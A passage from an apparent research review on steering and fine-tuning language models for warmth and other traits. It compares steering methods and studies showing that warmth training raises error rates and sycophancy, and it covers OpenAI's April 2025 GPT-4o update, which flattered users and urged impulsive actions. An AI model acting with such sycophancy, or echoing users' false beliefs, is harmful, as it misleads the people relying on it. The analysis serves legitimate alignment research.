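Heyman and Vandeputte asked why prompting does less damage. They ran the same reply through a model with and without a prompt for a trait, and subtracted the activations token by token. The prompt changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally on every token. So they trained a replacement that chooses its own strength for each token:

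$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $z$ is a steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to add based on the current activation. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ to match the steered activations to the prompted ones as closely as possible, using only replies in which the prompt worked. One version acts at a single layer, and another, A-PSR, acts at every layer.

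The table shows average scores out of 100 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, so that no method could gain an advantage by producing less coherent replies.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
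| Imitates prompt, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitates prompt, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitates prompt, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitates prompt, strength varies by token, all layers (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The ordinary steering vector performs badly when the model's replies must stay coherent. When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, it scored 46 to 75. Varying the steering strength by token helped considerably at a single layer but made little difference when the method acted on every layer, so acting on every layer matters more than varying the strength, the idea that inspired the design.

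A-PSR beat prompting on all three models, but the margin was clear only on Qwen. Developers train models to avoid all three traits, and that training may weaken prompting more than it weakens steering. Models aren't trained to avoid warmth, so steering would have less of an advantage over prompting for that trait.

Imitation was weaker for instructions about format, such as how many sections a reply should have. On Gemma 2 9B, A-PSR followed at best 71.9% of these instructions, while prompting followed 85.7%. Using both was better than using either alone. The single-layer version combined with a prompt reached 93.1% on that model with almost no loss of coherence, although coherence fell on some other models. When a prompt works but its effect is too weak, adding a steering vector may be more useful than replacing the prompt with one.

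### A wider test of side effects

SteerScope is the evaluation suite behind Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, and the others are two kinds of prompt, SFT and LoRA. The suite has 15 metrics. One scores how clearly a reply expresses the target, from 0 to 2, and three others cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

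- language and ability: relevance to the question, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and instruction following
- safety and reliability: truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with up to 500 target concepts. They scored side effects by dividing the loss on each of the eleven metrics by that metric's range and averaging the results. A score of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of a metric's range on average.

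A-PSR again had a strong effect, raising expression of the target by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger at its best setting, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR and some other methods increased expression of the target more than the main prompting method, in which a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, but they always had more side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Methods that trained their vectors mostly had a better balance of intended effect to side effects than those that only averaged and subtracted activations, as the ordinary steering vector does.

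Weighting all eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting. That share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when the weights were concentrated on a few metrics. A developer who cares about one particular side effect could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting. On the smaller model, some vectors even raised general knowledge scores at low strength, and reversing their sign removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

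These results are limited evidence about warmth or candor because the targets are general concepts from a catalog of patterns found inside Gemma 2, not values. The instructions for writing the prompts also call for references to the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question", so some loss of relevance is part of the task, whereas a warm reply can stay on the subject. Both models are also small and date from 2024. Most of the steering methods acted at layer 20 in each, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one.

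Yang and colleagues prepared every method in English, then tested it on the same questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. Retention is the gain in those four languages divided by the gain in English, with both gains measured on a combined score for expression, relevance and fluency.

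| Method | Target gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Retention, 2B | Target gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.94 |
| SFT | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.83 |
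| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.88 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the target. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) figures are based on only 13 to 15 concepts, compared with 50 for the others.

For most methods, the target trait increased about as much in the other languages as in English, but relevance fell further. With the ordinary steering vector on the smaller model, the target gain stayed at 0.31 while the loss of relevance more than doubled. A developer who checked only whether the trait was still present would have concluded that the change carried over well. Retention can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The method with the highest retention on the larger model, 1.23,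 had only a fifth of prompting's gain in English.

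## Whether training for warmth makes a model less accurate and less candid

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate, especially with users who are sad or mistaken. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this in October 2026 in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that most of the decline comes from the further training itself, not the warmth.

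A model can be inaccurate because it doesn't know a medical fact. It lacks candor if it gives the fact to a neutral user but goes along with a user who has it wrong. Both teams mostly measured accuracy, but each also ran a test that comes closer to measuring candor. Ibrahim and colleagues added the user's wrong answer to some questions, and Shi and colleagues pressed models to argue for false claims.

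### The argument in four steps

1. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other.
2. Language models learn from human writing, so they learn warm phrasing together with this habit of accommodation.
3. Training that makes warm phrasing more likely will therefore make accommodation more likely too, even if the training examples keep every fact unchanged.
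4. A model that accommodates its users will make more mistakes, above all when the correct answer contradicts the user.

Research on human conversation supports the first step, but the second is a hypothesis. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that the habit could also come from the people who compare replies for preference training, who may reward warmth over correctness.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give some reason to doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This suggests that the main source is the text that models learn from, including the example replies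 that developers choose for SFT.

The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues test the last two steps, by making models warmer and counting their mistakes.

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close and supportive friend. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had almost stopped rising.

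They measured warmth with a formula that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer, so the training did have the intended effect. Their ratings matter because the formula is a poor guide to how much warmer the models became. Shi and colleagues found that it agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge.

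The models then answered questions from four sets in their own words:

- TriviaQA covers general knowledge.
- TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.
- MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative.
- Disinfo has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims. (The researchers used 500 questions from each of the other sets.)

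GPT-4o marked the answers, and it agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After the researchers adjusted for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models got only 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set, so the average relative increase was about 60%. Asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, the warmth-trained Mistral-Small invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many believe he escaped.

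The researchers also added short user statements to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was about 11 points.

The abstract describes error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the main average is below that range, and the averages for sadness and false beliefs barely reach it. A breakdown in the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, shows where the higher numbers come from. The table gives the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, pooled across the four question sets.

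| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The preprint lists 90 combinations of model and condition. The rise was at least 10 points in 32 of them, 28 of which involved Mistral-Small or Qwen. The largest rise was 27.5 points. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model before training, the rise was always below 10 points. The headline range therefore describes the worst cases, and a typical rise is closer to 7 or 8 points.

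Sadness also widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions on average, but it did so in only three models and narrowed the gap in the other two. Testing only plain questions can miss a loss of accuracy. Llama 8B's warm version looked as accurate as the original until the user was sad or mistaken.

If accommodation caused the extra errors, they should increase most when the right answer contradicts the user, and on average they did. But a stated false belief added only 3.4 points to a gap that was already 7.6 points without one. The warm models made many extra errors even when the user had stated no belief. Some questions, such as the one about Hitler, invite a false answer anyway, but trivia questions usually don't, so something other than accommodation may have caused part of the loss of accuracy.

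### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that training had damaged the models in general. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so general damage remains a possible explanation for that model.

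Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were wrong slightly more often. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 percentage points.

The scores exclude refusals, except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. This could make the accuracy gap between the original and warm versions look larger for the two Llama models. The original Llama 70B declined to answer 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined only 50. If the declined questions were hard, excluding them made the original model look more accurate. Llama 8B shows a similar drop in refusals, but the other three models don't, so excluding refusals can explain only a small part of the overall result.

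The most important control tested whether training on rewritten chats makes models less accurate even when the replies aren't warm. The researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold replies, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original model's to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

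This is good evidence that the style of the replies matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold and warm replies may differ in other ways, and directness may help a model answer correctly. On plain questions, Llama 70B became 7 points more accurate after cold training, so much of the gap between its warm and cold versions comes from the cold version improving. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because cold training was less stable, so the cold model had less opportunity to get worse.

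The researchers also made models warmer with a system prompt, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. According to the preprint, the prompt raised Qwen 32B's error rate by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief. It lowered Llama 70B's error rate by 4 points on plain questions. Llama's error rate rose mainly when users were both mistaken and either sad or angry, and the increase was less than 4 points.

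### The reply: a control with no rewriting

Any fine-tuning pulls a model toward its training data and can weaken skills that the data doesn't exercise. Shi and colleagues call this distribution shift. ShareGPT consists of long, casual conversations, while the tests consist of single questions about facts and reasoning. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers can't attribute a loss to warmth without first training the same model on the same conversations with the original replies.

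A later study rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The first kept the original replies. The second used warm rewrites based on the earlier study's instructions. The third matched the tone to the message: direct for factual questions, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and legal topics, and warm for personal troubles. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on each version. Their 11 tests covered mathematics, logic, coding, truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy, general knowledge, safety, empathy and two kinds of medical question.

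Training on the original replies lowered Llama's mathematics score by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27, while the warm version of Llama gained 2 points and the warm version of DeepSeek lost 23. Excluding the empathy test, the neutral version scored lower than the warm version in 16 of 30 comparisons, higher in 11, and the same in three. This supports the objection, though unevenly. DeepSeek accounted for half of the neutral version's 16 lower scores, and on Llama the warm version scored lower in six of ten comparisons.

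Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples, drawn mostly from the same kinds of tasks as their tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts, one warm throughout and one with the tone matched to the task. The table shows how training on each set changed the scores, in percentage points, on the four tests closest to those in the earlier study.

| Test | Model | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm | Task data, all warm | Task data, matched tone |
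|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | −2 | −6 | 0 | +1 |
| | Qwen3 | −5 | −9 | −3 | +3 |
| | DeepSeek | −14 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | −9 | −9 | 0 | −3 |
| | Qwen3 | −9 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| | DeepSeek | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| MedQA | Llama | −2 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| | Qwen3 | −3 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| | DeepSeek | −10 | −9 | −2 | −4 |
| MASK honesty | Llama | −16 | −8 | −23 | −8 |
| | Qwen3 | +32 | +34 | −9 | +20 |
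| | DeepSeek | −26 | −11 | −13 | −6 |

Warm training on task data lowered scores on the first three tests little or not at all. This is the best evidence in the reply that a model can learn a warm style without losing factual accuracy. It doesn't show that any kind of data would work, because some of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets as the tests, and practice on similar questions may have offset a loss of accuracy.

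The results differ for honesty, which MASK measures by comparing what a model says about a fact when asked neutrally with what it writes under pressure, such as when someone requests an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Uniformly warm training on task data lowered MASK scores in all three models. The models with matched tone scored higher than the warm ones by 15 points on Llama, 29 on Qwen3 and 7 on DeepSeek. Both versions used the same prompts and reply author, so distribution shift can't easily explain the difference.

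These honesty scores call for some caution. The test has only 125 items, so Qwen3's loss of 9 points amounts to about 11 answers. The score can also swing for reasons unrelated to tone, as when Qwen3 gained more than 30 points after training on ShareGPT with either kind of reply. Writing a false article on request is also a different failure from misleading someone who wants the truth.

Matching the tone to the task also slightly reduced sycophancy. On opinion questions where the user's view was clear, the original Llama chose a different answer from the user 3.7% of the time. With matched tone, that rose to 9.6%. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, however, the uniformly warm models did as well as or better than those with matched tone.

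### Why the two controls gave different results

The cold control held up and the neutral control didn't. The two experiments differed in several ways that could account for this.

| | Cold control | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Author of the replies | GPT-4o, rewriting earlier replies | ChatGPT, unchanged |
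| Models | Llama 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, GPT-4o | Llama 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| Form of the answers | Free text | Mostly multiple choice, exact answers or code |

Shi and colleagues used about ten times as much data as the earlier study. They trained each model on it once, while the earlier study trained its warm models on its data twice, so each of their models was still trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats. They also used twice the learning rate for open models. More training on the same kind of chat gives a model more opportunity to drift.

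Who wrote the replies may matter as much, because the neutral and warm versions differ in authorship as well as tone. The original ShareGPT replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier and could easily be worse than what a newer model would write by itself. Training on them could make a model's answers worse, whatever the tone of the replies. A rewrite by a better model may fix some of their faults, which would help the warm version and hide some of the harm done by warmth. The cold control avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote both the cold and the warm replies.

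The studies also differ in model size. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of either of their two smallest models, one of which was Llama 8B. That was the only model both teams fine-tuned, and the one that showed general damage in the earlier study. Small models may degrade after almost any fine-tuning, while larger ones may lose accuracy mainly when the replies are warm. Neither study can test this, because Shi and colleagues fine-tuned no model above 8 billion parameters.

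The question format could hide an effect of warmth or create a false one. A model that has to pick A or B can't soften its answer, so a multiple-choice test may miss a problem that would appear in conversation. An exact-match test can make a warm model look less accurate than it is by marking correct but chatty answers as wrong.

Shi and colleagues may also have suppressed some of the warmth during testing. When they tested a model trained with reinforcement learning, they used a system prompt that forbids emotional language and pleasantries. They probably also used that prompt for the fine-tuned models, since ten of the original Llama's eleven scores match its scores under the prompt. The warm ShareGPT models still wrote more empathetic replies to counseling questions than the originals, so the prompt can't have removed all the warmth.

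These differences may also explain why sadness had so little effect in the reply, where Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to 1,664 test questions. The warm models trained on task data lost at most 5 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, about as much as the original models did, and their honesty scores rose. But many of the answers again had to be a letter or a bare number.

The reply's own prompt tests are evidence against its broader claim that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 8B the earlier study's warmth prompt, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its MedQA score from 55% to 43%. Prompting involves no training, so distribution shift can't explain these drops. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model organize its work. GPT-4o-mini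 lost only one or two points on TruthfulQA and MedQA. The effect of warmth therefore depends on the model and the task.

Another prompt instructed the models to put accuracy first and be warm only where that didn't interfere. With it, Llama's honesty score rose from 50% to 85% and its TruthfulQA score from 74% to 80%, and its replies were still somewhat more empathetic than with the minimal prompt. A model can be modestly warm without losing accuracy, at least when it is told which matters more.

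The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fine-tuning a small model on old chat data can make it less accurate whatever the tone, so some of the loss in the warmth study, especially on Llama 8B, may have nothing to do with warmth. Making every reply warm also seems to do some harm, mainly when honesty requires resisting the user. Shi and colleagues accept part of this explanation in their discussion, attributing the losses to both the data and the tone.

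A better experiment would use one model to rewrite the same replies in warm, neutral and cold styles, then train small and large models on each version and let them answer freely. Neither team has done this, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and a developer can't assume it will be either 7 points or zero.

### Training a model to resist its users

If warmth makes a model agree too readily, a developer might train it to keep its answer when users disagree, but users are sometimes right. If the person with the café plan replies to a doubtful forecast with only "I think you're wrong", the assistant has no new reason to change its answer, but it should reconsider if they mention that an office for 2,000 people is about to open next door.

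In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in two situations. In one, the model answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the other, the model answered incorrectly and received a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the unsupported suggestion 71% of the time and accepted the evidence 61% of the time. All four models accepted the evidence less often when the user presented the same information as a personal opinion.

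Ma and colleagues then used DPO to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. A second version, which they call joint training, also taught the models to accept evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Ideally, the model would give in less often and accept evidence more often.

| Question set | Giving in, resistance training | Accepting evidence, resistance training | Giving in, joint training | Accepting evidence, joint training |
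|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, resistance training cut the model's acceptance of valid corrections by 53.7 points. It had accepted evidence in about 80% of similar cases before training, so afterward it ignored most valid corrections. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both resistance and acceptance of valid corrections, so the two don't always conflict. Joint training worked on three of the four question sets for this model but less well for some other models.

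Qwen3 8B was an exception. It gave in only 17% of the time before resistance training, and the training made it give in more often on all four sets. This standard remedy could therefore worsen a model that already handles pressure well.

The cause may lie partly in how the models process the two kinds of message. Ma and colleagues computed one steering vector for giving in and another for accepting evidence, and the two pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities typically around 0.6. After they removed the overlap, 10 of 36 steering settings improved how the model handled evidence without making it give in more, up from 5.

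The notes always supported the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also accept false evidence. A sycophancy test that counts every change of answer as a failure would give these models better scores for the stubbornness they learned.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began returning users to an earlier version on April 28.

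A few days earlier, OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, the company writes that it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, but that qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. It adds that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI, which uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models, traced the problem to the feedback it used. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), as quoted in a forum post, the company admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

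OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update, and the company acknowledged in the title of its longer account that it had missed the sycophancy. Short-term approval is a poor way to detect this kind of fault. Someone told that their plan to resign tomorrow is brave may well give the reply a thumbs-up before facing the consequences of resigning. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that standard knowledge tests wouldn't have caught the fault either, since most of their warm models passed them.

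Willison (2025) found the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality. The second explanation is still a company's account of its own mistake, and no controlled experiment confirms the cause. If it is right, training on users' ratings can make a product more sycophantic, even though preference training added little sycophancy to the open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied. Those models weren't trained on thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT's users.

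After the reversal, OpenAI planned to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add safeguards for honesty. Given what Ma and colleagues found, anyone testing such a fix also needs to check whether the model still changes its answer when the user is right.

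## Side effects on caution and on other values

Making an assistant warmer may also change how often it warns the user with the café plan, how it weighs tradition, or which requests it refuses. Traits might move together for three broad reasons.

The side effects may come from the method rather than from warmth itself. Any change large enough to affect warmth might affect other traits too, or the warm examples might share some unrelated feature, such as length. In that case, a random steering vector of similar strength should have similar side effects, and so should training on the same prompts with ordinary replies. Shi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training on unrewritten chats.

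Alternatively, the traits may be linked because their meanings are related, as with warmth and patience. Such side effects should appear in every model, and people should be able to predict them from the traits' definitions alone.

A side effect may also come from how a particular model represents two traits. If its activations for warmth and agreement overlap, changing one trait will change the other, even though the concepts are separate. Side effects with this cause should differ between models, and removing the overlap should remove them. The model's activations should also predict them better than the traits' definitions do.

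More than one explanation can be true, because models learn from human writing, in which related ideas tend to occur together.

### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen's Value Alignment Tax measures how other values shift along with a target value. To create test items, they had a language model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. For each scene, the model then wrote one action that supports and one that goes against each of 56 narrow values, such as politeness or wealth, which belong to Schwartz's ten broader values. This produced 29,568 items, of which Chen and Shen kept 9,002 for testing.

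The model under test rates each action from 1 to 5. The rating becomes a score from −1 to 1, with the sign reversed if the action goes against the value. Averaging these scores gives the model's score $E(v)$ for each of the ten values. The target gain is the difference between the scores after and before the change:

$$\text{Gain}(v) = E_{\text{after}}(v) - E_{\text{before}}(v)$$

Dividing the average shift in each non-target value by the gain in the target value shows how much the non-target value moved per unit of intended change. If security is the target and rises by 0.20, while conformity rises by 0.10 and stimulation falls by 0.05, conformity scores 0.5 and stimulation scores −0.25.

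The last part is a ten-by-ten matrix $R$. Each entry is the correlation between the shifts of two values across the test cases, so it shows whether the two values move in the same cases. This is different from the average shift. If conformity rose by exactly 0.10 in every case, it would have a clear average shift but no correlation with security. One score summarizes the matrix:

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

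Here $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

Chen and Shen prompted four models with two, four or eight example decisions that consistently favored or rejected the target value. They tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, hedonism and stimulation. The table shows the gains with eight examples.

| Model | Security (strengthen) | Power (weaken) | Hedonism (weaken) | Stimulation (weaken) |
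|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Chen and Shen apparently reversed the sign of the gain for values they wanted to weaken, since they mark negative gains as failures and label one chart "directional target gain". Under the formula as printed, weakening a value would give a negative gain, and the prompts would have strengthened the value they were meant to weaken in 33 of the 36 tests where weakening was the goal. With the sign reversed, GPT-4o-mini's figure means that prompts against stimulation made the model favor it more. The same happened with two and four examples.

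A bigger problem is that the nVAT scores range from 0.09 to 0.15 across all these tests, but the printed formula can't produce a score below 1. Every value's shifts correlate perfectly with themselves, so the matrix has ten ones on its diagonal, which alone contribute √10 / √10 = 1. Chen and Shen must have left the diagonal out. If the other 90 entries all had size $r$, the score would then be $3r$, so the published scores imply typical correlations of only 0.03 to 0.05.

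Unrelated shifts would also produce small correlations by chance. With $N$ test cases, the chance score is about $3/\sqrt{N-1}$. If $N$ is the 9,002 test items, chance is 0.03 and the published scores are three to five times as high. If $N$ is the roughly 80 scenes those items come from, chance is 0.34 and the published scores are far below it, which would suggest another mismatch between the formula and the calculation. The paper doesn't make clear which $N$ is right, and it doesn't compare the scores with shuffled data. Even if the scores are above chance, knowing how one value moved in a given case would barely help predict how another moved.

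This weakens the paper's main conclusion, that similar gains can come with very different amounts of coordinated movement. It also leaves the link to Schwartz's theory uncertain. Chen and Shen report that the values most involved in these correlations, often conformity, tradition and security, sit close together on Schwartz's circle. But they also found that strong correlations often joined distant values, and they judged the match with the circle by eye.

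In one of Chen and Shen's examples, set at a crowded community health fair, the model at first offered to guide families to the services and watch their children. After a prompt meant to make it value power less, it chose to wait quietly and let families manage on their own. Chen and Shen picked this example because the change was large, but it shows how an instruction against seeking power could make an assistant less helpful.

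### Fine-tuning for the same four values

Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and DPO. The table compares the gains, averaged over several points in training, with the range for prompts on the same model. Positive numbers again mean success.

| Target | SFT | DPO | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Weaken power | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
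| Weaken hedonism | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

The paper's figures show a higher gain from SFT than from DPO only for stimulation, although its text describes SFT as having higher gains and less coordinated movement. DPO did better on power and slightly better on hedonism, but the SFT result for hedonism comes from a single point in training. Both methods lowered the model's preference for security when they were supposed to raise it. Prompts did much better on three of the four values, in line with Arora and colleagues' results for instruct models.

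### Steering one behavior and measuring 66 others

The Value Alignment Tax shows that values shift but cannot explain why. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested all three explanations on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviors, including empathy, thoroughness and strictness in refusing, and built a steering vector for each. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably shifted the behavior they were built for. The researchers tested each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, and an LLM judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4.

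Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths that still gave coherent text. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more examples and unrequested suggestions, or more terse.

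The side effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this check covered just six cases. Similarity between the written definitions of two behaviors also hardly predicted which side effects would occur, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10.

The simplest version of the storage explanation, that side effects come from overlapping vectors, also fits the results poorly. The angle between two vectors should then predict the side effects, but it explained at most 23% of their variation. Many side effects also depended on which of the two values was steered, even though overlap is the same in both directions. Among pairs where steering toward each value significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness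 made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues therefore looked at what happens to a change as it passes through the model. From ordinary replies, they learned a map $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, and a probe $r_j$ that recognizes behavior $j$ at the later layer. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

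$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

This prediction method needs at most about 2,000 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring all the effects directly takes 128,000 steered replies. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

The new method is useful, but its advantage over the older one is smaller than it looks. The older method, which compares the angles between vectors, got the direction right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth of predictions, and the difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant on any of the three models. The new method was better at ranking all the side effects of a vector, and it also works for behaviors that have no usable vector, but its rankings correlated only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones. Knowing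 which behaviors usually move, whatever the developer steers, was a better way to predict which would move most.

So these side effects seem to depend mostly on how each model processes a change, which a developer can only partly predict. The scores come from one LLM judge. An author who rated samples without seeing the judge's scores agreed closely with it on only four of 15 behaviors, though empathy was one of them.

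### Whether steering reproduces Schwartz's circle

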